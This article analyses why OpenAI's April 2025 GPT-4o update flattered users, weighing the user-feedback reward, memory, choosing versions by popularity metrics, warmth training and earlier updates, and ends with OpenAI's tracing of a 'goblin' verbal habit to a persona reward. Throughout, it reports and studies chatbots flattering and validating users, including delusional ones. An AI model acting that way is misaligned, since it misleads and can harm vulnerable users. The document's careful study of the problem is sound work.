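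The experiments make it plausible that memory amplified the new model's sycophancy. Models differ greatly in how they respond to a profile, and GPT 5.1's results show that the response need not be large, so HH could have been more sensitive than GG to the same stored facts. Suppose memory raised the rate of sycophancy from 10% to 15% with GG, but from 40% to 60% with HH. Replacing GG with HH would then raise the rate by 30 percentage points for people with memory turned off and by 45 for people with memory turned on.

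This fits OpenAI's statement that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases. It could also help explain why some users had much worse conversations than others, although differences in what they asked could too. But in this example, most of the jump remains when memory is off, and even the extra 15 points appear only because the model changed. For memory to explain most of the jump without new weights, OpenAI would have had to change what ChatGPT stored or how it used it at launch, then undo that change during the rollback. OpenAI has not described doing this.

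## Did choosing among versions by user metrics cause it?

The explanations so far concern what made HH flatter people. But HH was one of many versions of the April update, and OpenAI chose it over the others. That choice may have been the decisive mistake. OpenAI judged the versions partly by how much users liked them, and the most popular one was also very flattering.

### How HH beat the other versions

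The fullest account of the choice comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers made different versions of GPT-4o to improve it at science, coding and less definable traits such as intuition. OpenAI then picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

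By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success for ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who ran the product and oversaw the update, had worked at Dropbox and Instacart. He told reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research than about how many people used it.

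OpenAI says that in its A/B tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The company says it launched the April update because the users who tried it had responded well.

OpenAI does not mention rival candidates in its explanation. In its general description of updates, only one combined model goes through the launch checks. OpenAI would then use an A/B test only to decide whether to release that model, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it also used the test to help choose which model to release. OpenAI may have left the other candidates out of its explanation, but the claim that HH was chosen over them rests on what employees told the reporters.

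The A/B measures were all aggregates, and an average can rise even if a few people have terrible conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new version raises satisfaction by 2 points in 99% of conversations and lowers it by 50 points in the other 1%. Average satisfaction still goes up by about 1.5 points.

Another problem with return rates is that people in trouble may return more often. In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a monthlong study with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use could be a result of loneliness as easily as a cause. Either way, a company that measures success by daily returns would count these people as successes.

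The A/B test was also a poor check on the user-feedback reward, because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If training teaches a model to get more thumbs-up clicks by flattering people, a test that counts those clicks will make the training look successful.

### What the testers noticed

Hands-on testing gave OpenAI's staff a chance to catch problems the metrics didn't show, and the two accounts differ on how much they caught. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Some testers worried more about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behavior felt slightly off.

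Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which did the hands-on testing. A member of the team said HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate. Over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone, so OpenAI may have summarized the same complaint in milder words. The team may also have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a formal objection. The article describes the Slack channel before the decision to launch, but doesn't say when the channel was active.

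Each account also has a weakness. OpenAI was under criticism at the time and had an interest in saying that nobody had identified the problem. The employees spoke months later, after everyone knew what was wrong with HH, and people tend to remember vague doubts as clearer than they were.

If nobody recognized the behavior as sycophancy before launch, OpenAI mainly needed a better way to detect it, but if a team had already named the problem, OpenAI gave the warning too little weight. Even by its own account, the company knew of some unease and had to decide whether that was reason enough to hold back a model with good test results. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

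### Why choosing for popularity can bring flattery

When a company chooses among versions of a model for one trait, it can also change other traits linked to that one. Animal breeders call this a correlated response. For example, foxes bred for tameness also ended up with floppy ears.

Let *M* be a version's score on the measure used to choose, such as how often users return, and let *S* be its sycophancy. Express both in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two are linearly related,

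*S* = *rM* + *e*

where *r* is the correlation between them and *e* is the part of sycophancy that *M* does not predict, which averages zero. The version with the highest *M* then has an expected sycophancy of

E(*S*) = *r* × E(highest *M*)

Among five independent versions, the highest *M* averages 1.16. If *r* is 0.5, the chosen version's expected sycophancy is 0.5 × 1.16, or about 0.58 standard deviations above the average candidate's, even though nobody measured sycophancy or wanted more of it.

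The table gives the expected rise in sycophancy, in standard deviations, for other numbers of versions and other correlations.

| Versions compared | Expected gain on the chosen measure | Rise in sycophancy if *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.80 |

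The correlation matters more than the number of versions. Going from 5 versions to 50 less than doubles the effect, while raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples it.

These figures hold only if the versions' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution and the company chooses on *M* alone and measures it exactly. None of these conditions was quite met in April. The candidates shared most of their recipe, so the choice could act only on their differences. OpenAI had already filtered them by intelligence and safety scores, which may be correlated with sycophancy, positively or negatively. If a fifth of the variation in measured popularity is noise, the expected rise falls from 0.58 to 0.52. Five versions is also only a guess at what the reporters meant by a handful.

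The 0.58 is also an average over many such choices. The result of any single choice depends heavily on chance, and the chosen version is less sycophantic than the average candidate about 27% of the time.

Choosing by user metrics can favor sycophancy whether OpenAI compared several finalists or tested only one. Suppose a company makes one version at a time and releases it only if its popularity is above the average for such versions. The released versions will average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean in popularity. If popularity and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.5, the released versions will also average 0.40 standard deviations above the mean in sycophancy.

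Choosing versions by user metrics would favor sycophancy only if popularity and sycophancy were positively correlated, and OpenAI has not published a correlation for its candidates. The version called HH was both popular and sycophantic, but one version can't establish a correlation. In experiments, people rated a sycophantic model's answers as higher in quality, which suggests that the correlation is positive, but mixed results from collections of human choices suggest that it may be modest.

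Later events at OpenAI also fit a positive correlation. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and that in October Turley told employees the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the complaints may not have been only about the reduced validation.

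If users preferred HH in the A/B test, it is puzzling that so many people hated it within days. This may be partly because the loudest critics were not typical users. Lambert suggested that the new model might be a far better assistant for most purposes and fail only at personal reflection and debate. People may also enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, which a short trial would miss.

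### Why HH was sycophantic and why OpenAI released it

The A/B test did not change HH's weights, so HH would have been just as sycophantic if OpenAI had released another version. The selection explanation therefore does not compete directly with the others. The choice of metrics could explain why hundreds of millions of people ended up using HH, while its sycophancy could have come from the user-feedback reward or a combination of changes.

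The importance of the choice depends on what the other finalists were like. The jump from GG, the old version, to HH has two parts:

*S*(HH) − *S*(GG) = [average of finalists − *S*(GG)] + [*S*(HH) − average of finalists]

*S* is the percentage of sycophantic answers. The first bracket is how far the new recipes had moved the typical candidate, and the second is how much OpenAI added by picking HH from among the candidates. Suppose again that the rate was 10% for GG and 40% for HH, and that there were five finalists.

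| Rates for the five finalists | Average | Rise in the typical candidate | Added by choosing HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 38, 39, 40, 40 | 39 | 29 points | 1 point |
| 8, 10, 10, 12, 40 | 16 | 6 points | 24 points |

In the top row, picking a different finalist would have made almost no difference, so OpenAI could have avoided the problem only by withholding or changing the whole update. In the bottom row, any other finalist would have been fine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report how the other finalists behaved or whether the Model Behavior team preferred one of them.

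If the finalists' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, a rise of 0.58 standard deviations is only about 3 points. For the average effect of choosing the best of five to reach 30 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 52 points, which is impossible for percentages. Choosing among similar models can change the outcome a little, but a jump as large as the one in the bottom row requires that training had already produced at least one very sycophantic model.

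Choosing among versions by user metrics might have caused the sycophancy by favoring a chance result of training. Two runs of the same recipe can differ noticeably, so a recipe that usually produces a balanced model may occasionally produce a flattering one. If users reward flattery, a company that compares several runs and keeps the most popular will tend to keep the flattering one. Someone who later trained another model with HH's recipe might then find much less sycophancy and wrongly conclude that the recipe had nothing to do with it.

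Selection can also shape the recipe. If OpenAI judged individual changes partly by how much users liked the answers, the same correlation applied before anyone trained a finalist. This could have raised the rate for every candidate, so part of the first bracket may also result from choosing by popularity.

### Did OpenAI want a more flattering chatbot?

Many people suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it. Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought the change was deliberate, and that OpenAI had reversed it only because of the reaction.

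The published case for an engagement motive relies mainly on reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, says management approved HH to prioritize engagement metrics. It also links OpenAI's approach to the revenue growth needed to support a valuation of about $500 billion.

This goes further than the original article. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company gave performance metrics more weight than the testers' doubts, but not what the people in charge hoped to achieve. A manager could trust the A/B results simply because they looked like evidence of a better product. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, gave roughly this defense, saying that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI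 calls its aim "healthy engagement".

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI employees had debated the dangers of AI companionship as early as 2020, when the chatbot app Replika was using the company's technology. OpenAI therefore had reason to be wary of using return rates as a metric, but this doesn't show that it wanted the harm that could result.

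Lambert saw the sycophancy as only an error in training and evaluation. He had talked to leading people who train model behavior at several AI companies, and reported that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They had more immediate problems, such as deciding what a model should permit on sensitive topics. Lambert also thought OpenAI's culture favored useful answers over engagement, even when this hurt its business somewhat. Its staff might have overlooked the flattery because many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or different versions of a model, and so see less of what ordinary users see.

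Lambert also explained how well-meaning researchers could ignore the testers. Lambert estimated that OpenAI checked perhaps hundreds of signals before the release and that nearly all of them looked good. AI researchers build their careers on improving scores, so they find it hard to let a few colleagues' unease outweigh good results. Slightly odd models are also common. Many programmers, for instance, considered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor.

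These accounts can both be true. Lambert had talked to people who train models, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the measures used by the team that runs ChatGPT as a product. The trainers could have given no thought to retention while the product team chose among their models partly on that basis. Lambert was also writing in May 2025, six months before the article disclosed that HH had outperformed other versions on daily returns.

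The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI used return rates to judge HH, and gives some support to the claim that people inside the company had recognized that HH was sycophantic. It does not show that anyone set out to make the model flatter people, and the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The quick rollback is weak evidence about the company's motives, since a company interested only in engagement would also have withdrawn a product that its most vocal users were ridiculing.

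Motive also matters less to the cause than the argument implies. In the example with five versions, sycophancy rises by the same amount whether the company chooses the most popular version out of greed or a sincere wish to be useful. Motive matters more for whether OpenAI would make the same choice again. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that the pressure to choose popular models persisted, though it is not evidence about the April decision.

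### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI may have missed the problem or ignored the people who saw it, and its promised reforms address both possible failures. Before April, it used evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measures or testers' judgment, even when A/B results looked good.

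OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had already begun work on sycophancy evaluations and now had to speed it up. Some experts were astonished that OpenAI did not already have a sycophancy test, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

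If the company measures sycophancy, it can choose a popular version without also choosing a flattering one. Suppose it picks the version with the highest value of *M* − *kS*, which subtracts a penalty for sycophancy from popularity. If *k* equals the correlation *r*, this score is uncorrelated with sycophancy, so choosing on it does not change sycophancy on average. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain in popularity falls from 1.16 to 1.01 standard deviations, a loss of about 13%. This assumes that the company's measure of sycophancy is accurate.

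Like a rollback, a launch test can protect users from a sycophantic update without identifying the component at fault, and it does so before most of them encounter the model. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, the bundle gives sycophantic answers 40% of the time. A company that allows no more than 15% would block it whether A is the only cause, the effects add up or the problem requires all three. The company could then release another finalist that passes or keep the old version.

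But engineers who want to keep the improvements still don't know which change to remove. A bundle can also pass the test with a harmful change in it. If change A raises sycophancy by 20 points and change B lowers it by 20, the bundle passes, and the problem appears only when a later update removes B.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI released with its next major model that August, describes an offline sycophancy test on fixed messages that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and could draw out a bad response. The most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast main model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040, with lower scores being better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common with the main model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common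 for paying users.

The two kinds of test agree, which is encouraging because the A/B sample came from real use. In an independent comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But OpenAI's baseline was a later version of GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the scores how HH would have done or whether the new test would have stopped it.

They also do not show that the launch reforms worked. OpenAI had also scored answers for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the scores as a reward signal, so the improvement may have come from training rather than from rejecting bad candidates. GPT-5 was also a new model with many other changes, and the card does not report results for a version trained without the sycophancy reward, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed.

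Training against a measured trait may also teach a model to show it in ways the measure misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, acknowledges that making obnoxious flattery subtler is a large short-term improvement, but warns that the remaining sycophancy could be more dangerous because people will no longer notice it. The sampled A/B conversations don't settle this, because the scoring method would miss any flattery too subtle for it to detect.

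Several later system cards report on a related problem, emotional reliance, in which the user becomes dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compares the default models of August and October 2025, introduced new tests for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the new default models that ChatGPT received that August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no such section among its safety, health and alignment tests, though it describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of the model. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Tests for emotional reliance can't replace tests for sycophancy, because a model can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on the model.

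The August 2026 release also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default for paying users, were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from the previous default's 96.7%. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Those experiments tested for the harmful behavior itself, so they were much better evidence than the popularity measures of April 2025. Still, OpenAI again gave results from live users more weight than a warning from another test, and said it would investigate the disagreement after launch.

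## Was the model already becoming sycophantic?

On April 27, Altman complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count GG among the sycophantic versions. If they are right, the April update made an existing problem worse.

### Warning signs before April

OpenAI had noticed the flattery by February 2025. Members of its model behavior team told The Verge that they wanted to eliminate "empty praise" and make ChatGPT less of a "people pleaser", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*. The flattery therefore began at least two months before HH, though it may not have been getting worse.

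In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told reporters that the emails had drawn attention to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

OpenAI's release notes date the March update to the 27th, so GG was available for only the last five days of the month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say when in March the emails arrived. Unless most came in those five days, the people who sent them had been talking to a version older than GG, and the trouble began at least one update earlier.

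The emails could also have increased without any change in the model. ChatGPT's audience was growing, and if the share of strange conversations stayed the same, twice as many users would send twice as many strange emails. OpenAI wrote in May that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. An unchanged model would have more chances to validate people as more of them asked for such advice. Kwon's description of the behavior as new counts against these explanations, but he was recalling it months later.

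Altman's remark is better evidence about GG, because OpenAI gained nothing by extending the blame to an earlier update. Still, it was a casual post, and OpenAI's two later explanations call only the April update sycophantic and describe the restored version as more balanced. Both accounts could be true, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still too flattering. Fortune also attributed the change to "a series of updates", but it probably relied on Altman's post rather than separate evidence.

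ChatGPT's behavior after the rollback also points to a problem that HH did not create. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and they describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. HH was live for less than a week, so it can't have caused months of such conversations. But the reporters don't sort the cases by version, and some may involve versions later than GG. They also have no comparable count for 2024, so we can't tell from these cases when the problem began.

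### Which version OpenAI restored

Accounts of what replaced HH conflict. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, says OpenAI went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a version from November 2024. If so, the rollback also undid the January and March updates, and the improvement in ChatGPT's answers could have come from removing any of the three updates.

OpenAI almost certainly restored the late-March version. It wrote on May 2 that it had returned to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its release notes list updates in January and March, between the November and April versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the restored version's internal name and OpenAI's reason for keeping it. The newsletter gives no source for naming the November version. It may have confused ChatGPT's version history with the list of models for outside developers, where the November version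 is the latest GPT-4o with a date in its name.

### What a comparison with GG leaves out

Comparing HH with GG measures only what the April update added. If something made both versions sycophantic to the same degree, it cancels out of the difference. It can also make the April changes look more powerful than they would have been alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earlier cause was already at work in GG:

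| | Without the April changes | With the April changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the earlier cause | 5% | 15% |
| With the earlier cause | 20% (GG) | 45% (HH) |

HH's rate is 25 percentage points higher than GG's, and an investigator who has only those two versions would attribute the whole difference to the April changes. Without the earlier cause, however, those changes would have added only 10 points. The other 15 come from the interaction between the April changes and the earlier cause. The comparison also doesn't show the 15 points that the earlier cause adds to GG by itself. Removing that cause from HH would lower the rate to 15%, while removing the April changes, as OpenAI did, lowers it only to 20%.

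Such an interaction is plausible if the April training started from an already flattering model or used its answers as examples to imitate. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475 for a starting sycophancy rate of 5% and 0.16 for a rate of 20%. A small amount of training on the same reward would therefore have more than three times the effect on the more sycophantic model.

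The sycophancy in GG and HH may have shared causes from much earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy with SycEval, ELEPHANT and an older test of whether a model echoes the user's opinions. After supervised fine-tuning but before training on people's preferences, every model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

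If GPT-4o developed in the same way, both versions got much of their sycophancy from pretraining and example answers, and comparing them would not reveal that shared part. But these results are weak evidence of how much sycophancy the user-feedback reward could add, because the open models learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers. That method gives a model less room to exploit a score than OpenAI's reinforcement learning does.

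Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points to a different kind of background cause: OpenAI lost safety staff from May 2024 and reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing in April 2025. These changes might help explain why OpenAI failed to catch a sycophantic model, but not why training produced one. The brief also offers no evidence that the departed staff had worked on sycophancy.

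Public reaction cannot replace a proper baseline. If people post screenshots only when ChatGPT flatters them in more than 30% of conversations, a steady climb from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40% over four versions will look like a sudden break at the last one. OpenAI's description of the April update as "noticeably more sycophantic" suggests a real increase from GG, but it does not show whether that increase was larger than earlier ones.

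### Testing one version against another

Establishing a trend would require giving the same sycophancy test to successive versions of GPT-4o. The choice of test also matters, because in experiments by Yang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning made all three models less sycophantic on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two tests.

OpenAI has not published such a series for GPT-4o. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking how the April update had compared with earlier models on OpenAI's safety measures, and what tests had confirmed that the fixes worked.

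Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raised the second issue on May 8, soon after the rollback. His *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) argued that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, but also asked what those tests would have shown. By then OpenAI had withdrawn HH, which it had never offered to outside developers. Outsiders could still test the restored version for sycophancy, but could no longer measure how much it differed from HH.

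The only repeated measurement of GPT-4o comes from later in 2025. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues tested it through the API and found roughly the same balance of harmful and helpful behavior as in the mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, a test of how models respond to delusional users. This suggests the API version was stable between the two tests, but neither test covers the months before April.

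OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and four days later shut down the developer version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. Developers could still use the versions from May, August and November 2024. Comparing those three would show whether sycophancy was rising during 2024, but would miss the updates of early 2025, when the warning signs appeared.

### Did it come with the gains in math and coding?

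According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further than GG because doing so would have lost that update's improvements in math, science and coding. GG also had other aims, including a more collaborative feel, so the skills and the flattery may have come from different changes that shipped together. The improvements therefore don't show that making a model more capable also makes it more sycophantic.

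Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether training for skills makes a model sycophantic. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finished their training with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after that stage.

| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer (SycEval) | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
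| Echoes the user's opinion | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Validates people seeking advice (ELEPHANT) | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

OLMo 3 became much more likely to echo opinions, although it was never rewarded for agreeing. Soubki and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on arithmetic with suggested answers. But Tülu 3 hardly changed, and neither it nor OLMo 3 became noticeably more validating, the behavior closest to what ChatGPT users complained about. Training for skills can therefore increase some kinds of sycophancy, but it doesn't always. With only one training run per model, some of the differences may be noise.

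Results from other models suggest that capability and sycophancy aren't necessarily linked. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model better than GPT-4o at math and coding, in the same month as HH. That August, Sam Paech published results from Spiral-Bench, which tests how models behave toward delusional users. GPT-5 and o3 had the best safety scores, both above 86 out of 100, while Paech described GPT-4o as a "glazer", slang for a flatterer, The Decoder reported. DeepSeek-R1-0528, another strong reasoning model, had the lowest score, 22.4, so skill at reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee either good or bad behavior toward these users.

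A broader comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), also found no clear trend toward more sycophantic models over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and measured how far each model's first reply supported the user's leaning. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, each with the user leaning one way or the other. If sycophancy were strongly linked to capability, newer models should have been more sycophantic, because they are generally more capable. However, an average across companies could hide a few months of increasing flattery in GPT-4o, and questions about money give a model less occasion to praise the user extravagantly.

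The improvement in later models is also incomplete. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and did better on OpenAI's sycophancy tests. But when Kirgis and colleagues tested it in ChatGPT with a simulated delusional user, it still averaged almost one sycophantic behavior per turn and was sycophantic more often than it pushed back. OpenAI reduced sycophancy while improving the model's skills, so one can fall as the other rises, but this doesn't show that OpenAI could have separated them in GG within a few days.

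### Warmth as a shared cause

A link between sycophancy and warmth has much better support. The most direct evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies.

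Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some tests, they added a personal remark or a user's false belief to the question, such as the belief that London is the capital of France. The table gives the average increase in errors from warmth training.

| What the user wrote | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
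|---|---|
| Question only | 6.8 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Only about 4 of the 11 points in the third row come from a greater tendency to go along with the false belief, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no opinion. This increase in sycophancy is modest, but it appeared even though the researchers had changed only the style of the training examples and had not rewarded the models for agreement.

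Their control experiments are convincing evidence that warmth caused the errors. When they trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than in the original models. The extra training alone therefore did not cause the damage. Asking the same two models to be warm in the system prompt also produced more errors, though less consistently.

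Scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. This suggests that warmth and mathematical skill can vary separately, which supports the view that they just happened to appear together in GG.

Ibrahim and colleagues published the research in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The change from "makes" to "can" is sensible, since results from five models trained on one set of rewritten conversations cannot show that every way of making a model warmer has this effect.

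Warmth is a good candidate for a cause that GG and HH shared. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that over the years the Model Behavior team had helped turn ChatGPT's voice from "a prudent robot to a warm, empathetic friend". If OpenAI made the model a little warmer with each update, sycophancy could have risen gradually without affecting its math scores. The April changes would then have started from a model that was already less likely to disagree with users. But OpenAI has not published warmth measurements for any of these versions. The experiments also tested factual errors, and warmth may not affect those in the same way as it affects praise for a bad business plan.

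In recent models, reducing sycophancy can also reduce warranted support. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to prioritize accuracy. It used 390 cases to measure sycophancy and 110 to measure whether a model withheld validation from someone who deserved it. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by 24.3 to 57.0 percentage points. It also made all eight more likely to withhold deserved validation, and the increase was statistically significant for five.

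A blunt instruction to be accurate evidently suppresses some good responses along with the bad ones, though much less in some models than in others. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but the rate at which it wrongly withheld validation rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while wrongly withheld validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

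## Which tests would decide between the explanations?

Most of the explanations could be true at once. The user-feedback reward could have taught HH to flatter, memory could have made this worse for some users, and OpenAI could have picked the most flattering of several finalists, all after an earlier update had already made GG too flattering. Evidence for one of these is not evidence against the others, so a dispute over which one was the cause may have no answer.

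The explanations conflict on four points. The first is whether the user-feedback reward alone was enough to produce something like HH, or whether it needed help from other changes. The second is whether the effects added up or interacted, if several components contributed. The third is whether the jump came mainly from the model's weights or from the text that ChatGPT placed around the user's message. The fourth is whether choosing among the finalists mattered, which it hardly did if the others flattered people about as much as HH. How sycophantic GG already was determines how much of HH's behavior the April changes have to explain, but it doesn't settle any of these points.

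All four are factual questions about models that OpenAI trained. The company has since answered similar questions about a much odder habit.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

On April 29, 2026, a year after its first explanation of the sycophancy, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, which explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. It attributes the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose.

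In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many ways, so this comparison can't show which change caused the increase. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

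After GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger increase, OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average response in the other styles. If the models had merely picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused it, because the Nerdy system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, and people who choose such a personality may talk more about fantasy games.

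OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task written during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The company did not report how much higher the scores were or give figures for the other signals.

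This is still a correlation. Answers with goblins may have been more playful overall, and the playfulness may have raised their scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing the word and scoring the answer again, as Wang and colleagues did with headings and lists. But the reason for the higher score doesn't matter for predicting the direction of training. By the Price equation, a word becomes more common if the answers that contain it receive more total reward, whether or not the word itself caused the difference. How much this signal contributed to the total reward is more uncertain, because OpenAI did not publish its weight.

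The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without it. OpenAI tracked the two words during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations. That inference is reasonable, but another cause acting in both conditions could also have produced the parallel increases.

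Controlled experiments show that a habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one system prompt to train small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin", then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. With some other training prompts, it mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training. Across 120 models trained on goblins, sycophancy and two other behaviors, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two open models they started with. Whether the effects of rewarding a nerdy persona would spread therefore depends on how far that persona is from the default, which OpenAI did not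 report. The effects of the April 2025 user-feedback reward probably spread more easily, if OpenAI applied it to ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the company reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned from those examples to mention goblins too. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with an unexpected number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

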